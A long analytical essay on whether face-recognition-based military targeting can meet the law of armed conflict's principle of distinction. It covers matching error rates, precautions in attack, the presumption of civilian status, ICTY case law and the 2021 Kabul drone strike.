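# Can biometric targeting meet the law of armed conflict's principle of distinction?

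## How a face match could select a person for attack

Biometric targeting uses automated recognition of a person's body or behaviour to select or confirm that person as a target of attack. It usually relies on the face, because a camera can record a face from a distance and without the person's cooperation. Face recognition is familiar from borders and mobile phones, and armed forces have taken it up more recently. In *Legal Issues Arising From the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics*, the military lawyer Zwanenburg (2026) writes that it appeals to them because it can deny people anonymity, and notes that the United States and its partners used biometrics widely in Iraq and Afghanistan.

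The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, includes the principle of distinction, which permits attacks only on combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities and military objectives. Attackers must also do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful, a duty called target verification. No treaty deals specifically with military biometrics, so these general rules apply. The rules set no acceptable error rate, although a recognition system's error rate can be measured. This raises the questions of whether the accuracy measured so far can satisfy the law and what test could show that it does.

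### From a face to a match

A face recognition algorithm has three parts, according to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024): a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. When a man walks past a camera, the detector locates his face in the frame, then crops, straightens and shrinks it to a square, typically between 112 and 256 pixels a side. Fine detail such as skin pores disappears at that size. Human examiners value such detail because it helps them rule people out (a mole on one face but not the other can show that they belong to different people), but algorithms typically work without it.

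The feature extractor is a neural network that turns the square into a list of numbers called the template. Its first layer weights and combines the pixels into coarse patterns, and each later layer combines the previous layer's output into more abstract ones. Developers train the network on labelled photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, until pictures of the same person yield similar templates and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones. They rarely train it on images from the place where the customer will use it.

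The comparator then measures how close the man's template is to a stored one, treating each list of numbers as a point in a space of many dimensions. The output is a single number, the similarity score. Each developer picks its own scale, commonly 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, though some scores run from 0 to 19,000 and others from 2 to 3, and no standard governs what they mean. The score is not a probability, so 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the two faces belong to the same man. A low score does not show that they belong to different men, since a badly focused picture of the right man will also score low.

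The system's owner sets a threshold, often on the vendor's advice, and the system reports a match when the score reaches it. Sometimes the system produces no score because the camera fails to capture a usable face or the algorithm fails to extract a template from it.

The system can use the man's template in two ways. A one-to-one comparison checks his face against a single stored face, as a passport gate does. Engineers call this "verification", which is easily confused with the legal duty of the same name. A one-to-many search checks his face against everyone on a watchlist, which engineers call a gallery. Each entry on the watchlist carries a name or some other record, so the operator learns something about the man from a match. Britain's national measurement laboratory (NPL, 2025) says an accurate search should place the right person among the candidates, preferably first, and return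 nobody above the threshold when that person is not enrolled.

The score threshold for declaring a match can change whom a system identifies. *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025), a presentation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs independent tests of these algorithms, gives an example. A video clip shows one woman, Marcia, who is on the watchlist. The software loses track of her as she moves, so it runs three separate searches. One search ranks Mary first, with a score of 3.142, and Marcia third, with 1.626. Another gives Mary 2.901 and Marcia 2.798. The remaining search ranks Marcia first, with 4.498. At a threshold of 4.0, the system identifies Marcia once and nobody else, and NIST scores the clip as a success. At 3.0 it would also identify Mary, and at 4.5 it would identify no one.

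Other forms of biometric recognition follow the same steps of template, score and threshold. Gait recognition uses the way a person walks, which a camera can record when the face is hidden or turned away. Body recognition uses build and proportions, which remain visible at distances where the face is blurred, although clothing and loads alter the outline. Voice recognition uses speech, so it can work on an intercepted call without a camera, but Zwanenburg warns that synthetic voices can fool it. Combining several characteristics tends to improve accuracy. The NIST video evaluation excludes gait and body recognition, so its results apply only to faces.

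### Four error rates

Testers measure errors by running comparisons whose answers they already know. The table gives invented figures for one system, with a watchlist of 100 people, at two threshold settings.

| Error rate | What the tester counts | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate | One-to-one comparisons of different people that the system wrongly declares matches | 10 in 10,000 (0.1%) | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) |
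| False non-match rate | One-to-one comparisons of the same person that the system wrongly rejects | 20 in 1,000 (2%) | 100 in 1,000 (10%) |
| False alarm rate | Searches for people not on the watchlist that still return a match | 95 in 1,000 (9.5%) | 10 in 1,000 (1%) |
| Miss rate | Searches for people on the watchlist that fail to find them | 2 in 100 (2%) | 10 in 100 (10%) |

NIST's own names for the last two are the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the false negative identification rate (FNIR).

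At either threshold the false alarm rate is almost a hundred times the false match rate, though the algorithm is the same. The reason is that a stranger's face meets 100 stored faces in a search and only one in a one-to-one comparison. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula. If FMR is the false match rate and N the number of people on the watchlist, then

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

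which comes close to N × FMR when the false match rate is much smaller than 1/N. With a false match rate of 0.001 and 100 people enrolled, the full formula gives 9.5% and the shortcut 10%. Most search algorithms work through the watchlist one comparison at a time, and the formula fits them. A significant minority do not, and some of those hold the false alarm rate steady however long the list grows. For them a tester has to run real searches, because one-to-one results will not predict the outcome.

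Raising the threshold in the example cuts false alarms from 95 to 10 per thousand strangers but raises misses from 2 to 10 per hundred people sought. With the same algorithm and images, moving the threshold cannot reduce both. The owner has to choose a threshold by weighing the consequences of each error. For an attacker, a miss usually means a lost opportunity, while a false match may lead to a bystander's death, which argues for a high threshold. But poor images also lower the scores of the people sought, so a threshold high enough to exclude strangers may exclude nearly everyone the system is meant to find.

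Longer watchlists raise the false alarm rate. If the owner keeps the higher threshold but enrols 1,000 people instead of 100, the rate returns to 9.5% under the formula, and only a still higher threshold will reduce it. The National Academies expect the necessary increase to be slight in principle, because the highest score among strangers grows slowly with the size of the list, just as the tallest person in a group of 10,000 is not much taller than the tallest in a group of 1,000. This reasoning fails for family members. Identical twins, about 0.4% of births in the United States, almost always produce high-scoring false matches. In a large database with many twins, a threshold strict enough to remove these errors would cause so many misses that the system would be useless.

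As Hom and colleagues explain, testers normally measure the false alarm rate on people who are not on the watchlist. The rate therefore usually excludes cases in which the system mistakes one person on the watchlist for another, such as Marcia for Mary.

### Three uses of a match

An armed force can use face recognition long before any attack, to build a list of targets. Analysts might take a face from footage of a militia parade and search for it in a database of identity cards to obtain a name. Police investigators already work similarly. They usually set the similarity threshold to zero, so the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces whether or not the person is in the database. The National Academies point out that the false alarm rate of the software alone is then 100%, and the outcome depends on a human reviewer, who may have little training or time. If the analyst picks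 the wrong candidate, that man's name and photograph go onto the target list, and the mistake persists because every later match to him will be technically correct.

Confirmation happens closer to the attack. A commander has already decided to strike a named person, a drone's camera shows someone at the expected place, and software compares that person's face with the target's before a human gives the order. If the camera shows one man at one house, the software makes only one comparison, and the intelligence that led the drone there is separate evidence of who he is. If the drone scans a market for the target, the software compares his face with every face in view, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the crowd, as it does with the size of a watchlist.

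A weapon could also attack on the match alone. Its operators would load one or more templates and send it to search an area, and a match score above the threshold would trigger the attack. Zwanenburg gives biometrics inside an autonomous weapon as the case in which a machine, rather than a commander, decides what to do after a match. No reviewer would compare the two faces, so only the threshold would protect a passer-by who resembled the target, unless the designers had built in another check.

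A weapon that detects "a person" or "a tank" differs from all of these because it assigns an object to a class without identifying anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes a similar division among systems that process faces: detection establishes that an image contains a face, analysis estimates traits such as age or sex, and recognition in the strict sense links the face to an individual. In law, an enemy tank is a military objective by its nature, so classifying it correctly nearly establishes that the target is lawful. Correctly classifying a target as a person does not, since a flawless detector of people would pick out soldiers, medics and children alike. A correct biometric match identifies an individual, but its relevance to whether the target is lawful depends on the information recorded about that person. Error rates from recognition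 tests do not apply to detectors either. A detector can miss an object or misclassify it, and Hom and colleagues do not report detection errors as such in their recognition tests.

### Whom an attacker may target

The first rule in the Red Cross study's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* is that parties to a conflict must distinguish between civilians and combatants. As customary law, it binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. The main definitions are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions (text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Combatants are members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, except medical personnel and chaplains. The enemy may generally attack them whether or not they are fighting at the time. Civilians are, roughly, everyone else, and they are protected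 from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

The Protocol does not define direct participation in hostilities, and the usual starting point is guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), excerpted in its online casebook. Under the guidance, a specific act must meet three conditions to count as direct participation. It must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects protected from direct attack. It must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. Laying a mine on a road that troops use would normally qualify, but growing food that fighters later eat would not.

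Members of armed groups often wear no uniform and return to their families between operations. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), an article on the US Defense Department's law of war manual, summarises the Red Cross guidance on them. A person with a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting fighting role in an organised armed group, is in effect a combatant, and the enemy may target them at any time until they really leave the group. Someone who joins in a single attack remains a civilian and regains protection when their participation ends. The most obvious military use of a stored face is to identify people with a continuous combat function, because they can look like everyone around them and, on this reading, may be lawful targets even at home.

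A fighter can also become *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". The ICRC applies the term to a combatant who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. Attackers must spare him as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. His status can change within seconds, without any change to his face.

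Where an attacker doubts whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one.

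## What the law requires of an attacker who may be mistaken

The law of armed conflict already has rules for an attacker who acts on a mistaken belief. They depend on what the attacker knew, what the attacker could have found out and whether the belief was reasonable. Biometric systems complicate these rules because a commander can know before the first attack roughly how often the system will be wrong.

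### The treaty rules and the states they bind

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I sets out the principle of distinction, which applies at all times and covers objects as well as people. Article 51 prohibits making civilians the object of attack unless they are directly participating in hostilities. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one.

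Article 51 also bans attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. This rule, known as proportionality, concerns bystanders near a lawful target. It cannot excuse killing a civilian whom the attacker selected by mistake, because that civilian was the object of the attack.

Under Article 52, which covers objects, an attacker may strike a building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about a house, school or place of worship, the attacker must presume that it has no military use. Recognising a fighter's face at a window is therefore not enough to determine whether the attacker may strike the house.

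Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires commanders to take constant care to spare civilians in their operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. If two targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians less. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit.

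After deciding to attack, an attacker still has a duty under Article 57(2)(b) to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The paragraph does not limit this duty to planners, so it can apply to a drone operator who sees something the planners did not. Suppose software matches a man's face from one camera angle, and a clearer frame ten seconds later gives a score far below the match threshold. An operator who can still divert the missile has to consider what the new score means. If the weapon has lost contact with its operator, no one can act on the new score unless the designers have built in a way to abort.

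About 175 states have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey have not, but most of these rules bind them anyway as customary law. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) found in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) that the bans on attacking civilians and on indiscriminate attacks are customary and apply in all armed conflicts. The aid organisation Diakonia traces the duty to take precautions to Rule 15 of the Red Cross study of customary law. According to the ICRC casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities are customary in both international and non-international conflicts. This matters because many of the people an army might want to recognise by face belong to armed groups. The rule on doubt in Article 50 is less clearly customary.

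### What "feasible" covers

The Protocol does not define "feasible". Zwanenburg (2021) explains in *Know Thy Enemy* that it usually means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Relevant circumstances include the equipment available, whether it is more urgently needed elsewhere, the importance of the target and how quickly the attacker must act. For biometrics, Zwanenburg adds whether the force has equipment in the area that works at a distance, whether it can return a result before the target disappears, and how accurate it is in that day's dust, fog or heat.

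A force that has such equipment may be obliged to use it, though a force that lacks it does not breach the duty by attacking without it. Zwanenburg cites the military lawyer William Boothby, who thinks doing everything feasible would include obtaining all the reasonably available biometric data on the intended target. Boothby would also expect attackers to take reasonably available steps to check that the sources of the identification are reliable and the equipment is working. Where it is reasonably easy, he would expect them to check that malfunction, interference or spoofing has not corrupted the result.

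A commander may act on what is known at the time, but must also make a reasonable effort beforehand to find out what is relevant. On this reasoning, a commander who has never asked how often a recognition system errs cannot plead ignorance of its error rate if the testers could have supplied it. If nobody has tested the system under conditions like those of the attack, the lack of testing is itself a reason for doubt.

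Feasibility might also be expressed as a number. In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) argues that armed forces using AI will have to turn the law's vague terms into figures that software can process. In Vestner's example, a precaution might count as not feasible if its chance of preventing civilian harm is below 20% and it conflicts sharply with military constraints. The second condition is essential because a precaution that is unlikely to prevent harm can still be easy to take. If the target is asleep and the drone has fuel for hours, waiting a few seconds for another image is plainly practicable, even if it would prevent a mistake only one time in twenty.

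Feasibility also depends on the staff and equipment a state chooses to maintain. The US Defense Department created a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and has since dismantled much of it. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the department's civilian protection centre lost most of its employees and gave up a database of records while building an AI assistant to speed up its work. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the programme against the advice of senior officers, and that it may be partly restored. An officer planning a strike can use only the analysts who remain. But if feasibility depended solely on the resources available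 to that officer, a state could reduce its legal duty by cutting staff. The duty of constant care covers military operations as a whole, so it is the better basis for holding the state responsible for those cuts, although the Protocol does not specify how much capacity a state must maintain.

### The rule on doubt

Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Applied literally, this rule would prohibit almost any attack on someone out of uniform, because some doubt nearly always remains. In practice, states and courts allow attacks despite some doubt, but they disagree about how much doubt is acceptable.

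The drafting history supports reading Article 50 as requiring soldiers to treat someone as a civilian when they actually have doubts, rather than to begin with a formal presumption and then rebut it. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, draw this inference in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). They report that the negotiators deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in Article 50, partly so that soldiers would understand it more easily. The negotiators kept "presumed" for objects, and for captured fighters who claim prisoner-of-war status, whose cases a tribunal can later decide.

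Several parties to the Protocol interpret the rule more permissively. The United Kingdom applies it only where there is "substantial doubt". Under Norway's manual, attackers weigh the degree of doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not carrying it out. Denmark's manual lists situations in which its forces do not apply the presumption.

The United States has moved in the other direction, at least in its wording. From 2015 its Law of War Manual denied that customary international law contained any presumption of civilian status, though it barred attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". It warned that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Since July 2023, the manual has required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information available at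 the time indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, and stressed that commanders may still make timely decisions based on good-faith assessments of the available information.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Nasu and Watts argue that the new wording goes further than the Protocol because the presumption applies even when the attacker has no doubts. A companion essay in Articles of War, *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns*, says the wording may simply restate the older guidance on good faith and available information. The change would matter most when the attacker knows nothing about a person. Under the revised manual, the attacker needs some positive information before firing, and a face match to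 a known fighter would count. The manual does not specify how reliable the information must be, and a footnote warns against treating the presumption as a set of courtroom rules of evidence.

Nasu and Watts consider it unsettled whether the doubt rule binds states that are not party to the Protocol. The Red Cross study does not list it as a numbered rule, although the commentary on Rule 6, which concerns civilians' loss of protection, gives it some support. The case for a customary rule is stronger if the United States now applies the presumption because it believes custom requires it. But custom depends on what many states do and believe, so a change in one country's manual cannot settle the question.

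### How sure an attacker must be

The fullest judicial answer comes from the ICTY's trial of Stanislav Galić, who for almost two years commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. The case concerned sniping and shelling that killed civilians. The judges held that an attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available, that the person is a combatant. The factors they thought relevant included clothing, activity, age and sex. A stored photograph could also be relevant if it is linked to information about the person's status, since a name alone may not show that someone is a combatant.

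The same judgment sets a different test for convicting an individual. The prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant. Doubt about the target's status protects the possible civilian before an attack but protects the accused at trial, so an acquittal does not prove that the attack complied with the law.

The Red Cross guidance on direct participation in hostilities takes a similar approach. It requires the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, not the certainty required in a criminal trial. A drone crew that has watched a house for a day can usually be much more certain than a soldier under fire, so the law requires more certainty from the crew.

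Zwanenburg likewise describes the relevant doubt as the level that would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances question the person's status. He concludes that the less reliable the biometric technology is in those circumstances, the less likely an identification is to overcome the doubt. The legal test therefore takes accuracy into account but sets no minimum level.

Suppose a face match, an intercepted call and an informant's report lead a commander to estimate a 70% chance that the man in view is a fighter. If the law required only a balance of probabilities, meaning a chance above 50%, the commander could attack. Vestner treats this standard as the minimum, reasoning that below 50% the uncertainty would exceed the certainty. But at 51% the attacker would still have an almost even chance of killing a civilian, which most people would call doubt. The 50% line is therefore more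 persuasive as a minimum than as a standard that permits every attack above it.

A near-certainty standard would forbid the attack at 70%. The Obama administration adopted such a standard in 2013 for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities, requiring near certainty both that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians. It adopted the standard as policy and did not accept that the law of armed conflict required it. The policy still shows that a military can work to a strict standard when it has time to watch and wait, but it is weaker evidence of what troops can achieve during a ground battle.

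On a sliding scale, the certainty required would depend on the situation. 70% might be enough if the man is setting up a mortar, but it would not be enough if he is asleep and the drone can keep watching. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a particular certainty threshold because it does not reflect how armed forces select targets. Under Norway's manual, attackers similarly weigh doubt against the consequences of holding fire.

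A sliding scale could make a poor identification seem justified if the target is important enough. In the Galić case, the ICTY judges rejected an earlier formula under which attacking civilians was an offence only when military necessity did not justify it, because the Protocol allows no such exception. A sliding scale fits that ruling better if urgency affects how much checking the attacker has time to do. A valuable target may justify acting before every check is complete, but it does not make the man in view any more likely to be a fighter.

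No treaty, court or military manual discussed here gives a minimum probability. Vestner acknowledges that the Protocol gives no clear guidance on the degree of certainty, and mentions 80% only as an example of a figure an armed force might choose. Vestner would allow that figure to vary with the situation, the target and the potential collateral damage. Any such figure would have to measure the chance that the target is lawful. Neither a similarity score of 0.8 nor a false match rate of 20% or 0.2% measures that chance.

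The ICTY's one prominent attempt to set a numerical margin failed on appeal, though it concerned artillery rather than identification. In the case of Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the trial judges in 2011 treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a military objective as aimed at it, and used more distant impacts as evidence of unlawful shelling. In 2012 the appeals judges found that the trial judges had not adequately explained how they derived the 200 metres from the evidence, and by a majority they acquitted Gotovina. They did not rule out numerical evidence of accuracy, but the case suggests that a court would want any figure to be specific to the weapon and the conditions of its use.

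### Honest mistakes and the Kabul strike

Target verification is a duty of means, which requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check the target but not to guarantee that the check is right. An attacker can therefore comply and still kill a civilian. A commander who fires without checking breaches the duty even if the victim turns out to be a fighter.

Under the Galić test, a mistake excuses an attacker only if it is reasonable as well as honest. A commander might sincerely believe a match because the software has never been wrong before, but that belief would not be reasonable if the image was blurred and another sensor showed a child. The reasonableness requirement matters because, as Vestner notes, operators may rely too heavily on a computer system's recommendations, a tendency known as automation bias.

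A war crime requires more than a failure to take precautions. Under the Protocol, the attacker must act "wilfully", which the ICTY judges read to include recklessness but not mere negligence. They adopted a description of recklessness as the attitude of someone who is unsure of a result but accepts that it may happen. A careless analyst may therefore escape criminal liability even though the state has breached its duty to verify.

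The law is less clear about whether a state is responsible when everyone involved acted reasonably. On one reading, a state violates distinction only if its forces knew, or should have known, that they were attacking a civilian. The Galić test supports this reading because it makes the prohibition itself depend on reasonable belief. On a stricter reading, the state owes reparation because its forces did attack a civilian, and the mistake protects only the individuals involved from punishment. A biometric system that killed the wrong person despite every feasible check would raise this question.

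The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how much depends on how reasonableness is assessed. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. They followed such a car for about eight hours and took its stops, and the containers men loaded into it, for preparations for a bombing. They did not know the driver's name. When the car entered a courtyard, a drone fired a missile at it.

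The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had investigated the strike.

The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and announced his findings that November. He found no violation of law, including the law of war, and called it an honest mistake. He attributed it to execution errors combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief), and to communication breakdowns. Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, although Said maintained that this was easy to miss in real time. The department later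 decided not to punish anyone.

The crew's situation is the strongest support for Said's conclusion. They had a specific warning, a recent massacre and little time, and they believed they were preventing another bombing. But Said was an inspector general within the armed forces, not a judge, and an honest belief meets only part of the legal test. He recommended measures to counter confirmation bias in the teams that direct strikes, better sharing of information among them and a review of how they check for civilians before firing. If those measures were practicable before the strike, the United States may not have done everything feasible. That criticism applies more to the organisation than to the crew, who could use only the procedures and information they had.

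The Kabul strike also affects how lawyers should judge later errors. Once an official review has identified confirmation bias as a cause of mistaken attacks, a state will find it harder to claim that the next such error was unforeseeable. A state can get a similar warning from a laboratory report on a recognition system before anyone has died.

### When the error rate is known in advance

Suppose tests in realistic conditions show that a biometric system, used with its normal procedures, selects a civilian in two of every hundred attacks. This invented figure differs from a false match rate because the chance of attacking the wrong person also depends on who is present and how many faces the system searches. A commander planning a hundred attacks would know that misidentification will probably kill about two civilians, but would not know who they will be.

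One argument is that this knowledge makes using the system unlawful. Unlike someone who makes a single unexpected mistake, this commander accepts in advance the possibility that a civilian will become the object of attack, which seems to fit the definition of recklessness in the Galić judgment. The value of the other 98 attacks cannot offset the two deaths, because proportionality applies only to incidental harm. The duty of constant care strengthens the argument because it covers operations as a whole, so it can apply to the decision to field the system as well as to each attack.

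The opposing argument is that human soldiers also misidentify people. Armies seldom measure how often, but any experienced commander knows that it happens. If awareness of some error were enough to make an attack reckless, almost every attack on a person out of uniform would be a crime. The ICTY judges avoided that result by also requiring proof that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant. In the example, each attack has a 98% chance of selecting a lawful target, which would meet a balance-of-probabilities standard and perhaps a near-certainty standard. Treating the measured error rate as unlawful in itself would also give armies a reason not to test their systems.

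The second argument is stronger as a response to the error rate alone, but it does not excuse errors that the attacker could have avoided. If the drone had time to take a second image that would have prevented one of the two deaths, attacking without it breached the duty to do everything feasible. A commander who sets the threshold too low in order to get more targets also breaches that duty. Test results can make a commander's duty more demanding by showing which precautions work.

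A system may also be much less reliable in some attacks than its average error rate suggests. It might select a civilian once in 500 attacks in daylight but once in ten at dusk. A commander attacking at dusk could not reasonably rely on the overall rate of two in a hundred, because better information about that attack was available. For the same reason, a system that errs less often than soldiers on average may still be the worse choice for a particular attack. A fair comparison includes every alternative feasible at the time, including waiting or using soldiers and software together.

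A separate dispute is whether a known error rate makes attacks indiscriminate. Article 51(4)(b) covers weapons and methods that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. The ICTY applied this to unguided rockets in its 2007 judgment on Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces fired them at Zagreb in 1995. At maximum range, the rockets could stray by about a kilometre. The judges concluded that they could not hit specific targets from that distance, and that the presence of military targets in the city was irrelevant. By analogy, a recognition system that selected strangers about as often as the people sought would not really direct the weapon at anyone in particular.

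The analogy is much weaker for a system that usually selects the right person. Such a system can direct an attack at a specific individual even if it occasionally fails, just as a guided missile is not an indiscriminate weapon because some guidance units are faulty. Article 51 does not specify an error rate at which a method becomes one that the attacker cannot direct. The Martić judgment suggests that conditions of use matter as much as design, since the range from which the rockets were fired was central to the judges' reasoning. A system might therefore be lawful when it compares one face at close range but indiscriminate when it searches a distant crowd, and a weapons review under Article 36 should examine that difference.

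How much the error rate matters also depends on what else the attacker knows. In a confirmed strike on a named man at his house, the match adds to earlier intelligence, and a human can still call off the attack. With a weapon that attacks on the match alone, the people who launch it must reasonably believe, before it has scanned anyone, that whoever it selects will be a lawful target. They may know where it will search and who is likely to be there, but they have little else to support that belief except the system's accuracy. Zwanenburg cautions that biometrics alone may not be enough to respect distinction. An error rate that leaves a confirmed strike lawful could therefore make launching such a weapon unlawful.

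## Whether knowing who someone is shows that they may be attacked

An attacker using a face recognition system that never made a false match would still not know whether the law permits killing the person it identified. Distinction depends on a person's status, such as membership of the enemy's armed forces, or conduct, such as firing a rocket, and a face reveals neither. Zwanenburg accepts that biometrics cannot identify a person's legal status as such, but argues that they can help indirectly when the attacker already has information about that person. For example, software could recognise the voice of a man the attacker knows is an enemy commander.

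Anyone who relies on a biometric match to attack assumes four things: that the person in view is the one in the record, that the record was right when an analyst made it, that it is still right, and that the person is not surrendering or wounded. Recognition software supports only the first assumption. Suppose 99% of its matches are correct, and 90% of the people it correctly matches are lawful targets at that moment. The chance that a match identifies the right person and that the person is a lawful target is then 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. Perfect matching would raise this only to 90%, while perfect information about status would raise it to 99%.

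### What a correct match adds

The enemy may attack a uniformed soldier because he belongs to the armed forces, and his uniform already shows that he does. His name usually makes no legal difference, so if software mistakes one infantryman for another, the attacker still hits a lawful target. A match adds more when the soldier is in civilian clothes, because a link to an army's current personnel file is strong evidence of membership. A match can also protect medics and chaplains, who wear uniforms too. For example, a match to a medical officer's file should stop an attack.

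A member of an armed group with a continuous combat function may wear nothing that distinguishes him from civilians, so a match can be much more useful. Suppose intelligence officers have established over several months that a man commands a rocket unit. If a drone's camera later shows six men leaving a building, a correct match lets the crew identify one of them as the commander. How much a match proves depends partly on a legal dispute. On the Red Cross's reading, a match to the group's payroll might identify an accountant who is still a civilian. Another view, now widely held, treats members of an organised armed group much like soldiers, so the same match would come close to justifying an attack.

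A farmer who occasionally lays mines for an armed group loses his protection only while he is doing so. If software correctly recognises him at a market a week later, he has regained that protection, and the match is no ground for attacking him. If a camera shows him burying a mine, his conduct makes him a lawful target whoever he is. A match has some value when the crew sees him digging beside a road and cannot tell why. He is more likely to be laying a mine if he has done so before, but knowing his record may also lead the crew to see a mine where there is only a ditch. Confirmation bias of this kind contributed to the Kabul strike. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, argues that judging direct participation requires a qualitative assessment of the circumstances, which would be hard to turn into code. Even lawyers who favour face recognition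 in targeting accept that it does not help with sporadic participation.

A correct match can endanger a listed fighter who has surrendered. His face still resembles his old photograph, so the software returns a high score, and an attacker who treats the score as permission to fire will kill a protected man. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, also by Andersin, makes the same point about anyone who is *hors de combat*. Surrender tends to be visible, but a man who leaves an armed group may just stop turning up, and a drone's video will not show that he has left. An attacker who has no sign of the man's departure may reasonably believe that he still fights, but that belief becomes harder to defend as the record ages. The law of armed conflict does not allow attacking him as punishment for what he did in the past.

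Recognition could help protect former fighters if a force kept a second list, of people who had surrendered, accepted an amnesty or otherwise left, and checked every proposed target against it to rule those people out. Absence from the list would not show that someone may be attacked, since many who leave would never appear on it.

### The case for face recognition in targeted killings

Lawyers who defend face recognition in targeting concentrate on targeted killings, which are planned attacks on a specific person whom the attacker does not hold in custody. They want to judge the technology by its normal use, in which a match adds to other intelligence and supports a human decision. An imagined drone that hunts faces without limits of time or place, and without any way to abort, seems to them a poor basis for a legal rule. Their central argument assumes four conditions:

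- The intended target is a lawful one.
- There is an imminent need to neutralise that person.
- The attacker expects no excessive harm to civilians nearby.
- No less-than-lethal means would remove the threat.

Under these conditions, the main remaining question is whether the person in view is the intended target. Without recognition software, a force might have to send agents close enough to see the target's face, at considerable risk, or mount a larger operation that endangers more civilians. A drone could instead compare faces from a distance. Software is not affected by fear or combat fatigue, and a strict threshold can limit it to reporting close matches. On this argument, face recognition improves distinction because it helps the attacker hit the person whom the planners found to be a lawful target, and not someone nearby.

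The defenders compare two operations. In one, a drone reports a match and the commander of a unit on the ground orders the attack. In the other, a drone finds a match to a woman who is alone in a secluded place and attacks her without a further order. The defenders see no legal difference between the two if the commander acts on the match immediately, without checking it. In their view, a human makes a difference only by corroborating the match, either before the result reaches the unit or just before the attack.

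They regard this human check as the main safeguard available today, because recognition software is very accurate on good photographs but much less reliable in the field. They would drop the check if software also outperformed people, whose accuracy they put at 97.53%, in field conditions. Until then, they accept that an attacker who doubts the target's identity may have to call off the attack, particularly if the threat is not immediate and another opportunity is likely.

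On this account, a false match would not automatically break the law. If the person wrongly matched was another fighter, the attack would not on its face violate distinction. If the person was a civilian, the attack's legality would depend on whether the attackers had met the usual duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. The defenders accept that someone could argue that an attack based on an unreliable system was indiscriminate.

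The argument is persuasive within its conditions, but the condition that the target is lawful assumes that the person's status has already been settled. An army can meet that condition much more easily for a commander whom analysts have followed for months than for thousands of people on a list that software helped to compile. The conditions about imminence and less-than-lethal means are also stricter than the usual rules for attacking an enemy fighter, so the argument does not cover every attack an army might consider lawful. All four conditions must hold when the drone fires, not only when planners approve the operation, because the woman in the secluded place may surrender after the software has matched her face.

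The defenders' point about hitting the wrong fighter also needs qualifying, because the planners will have estimated the harm to bystanders for one person in one place, and that estimate may be worthless for a strike on someone else's house.

### When the law might require a match

The duty to do everything feasible may oblige a force that has face recognition to use it. Zwanenburg supports this argument by citing the legal scholar Leah West, who thinks face recognition could significantly reduce civilian casualties while making attacks more effective. Andersin is much more critical of the technology but also accepts that there may be a duty to use it.

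The possible duty applies to few forces at present. A force can benefit from a match only if it has enrolled the people it is likely to target and can capture a usable image or voice sample from a distance. Zwanenburg thought in 2021 that few states, and even fewer armed groups, could do so.

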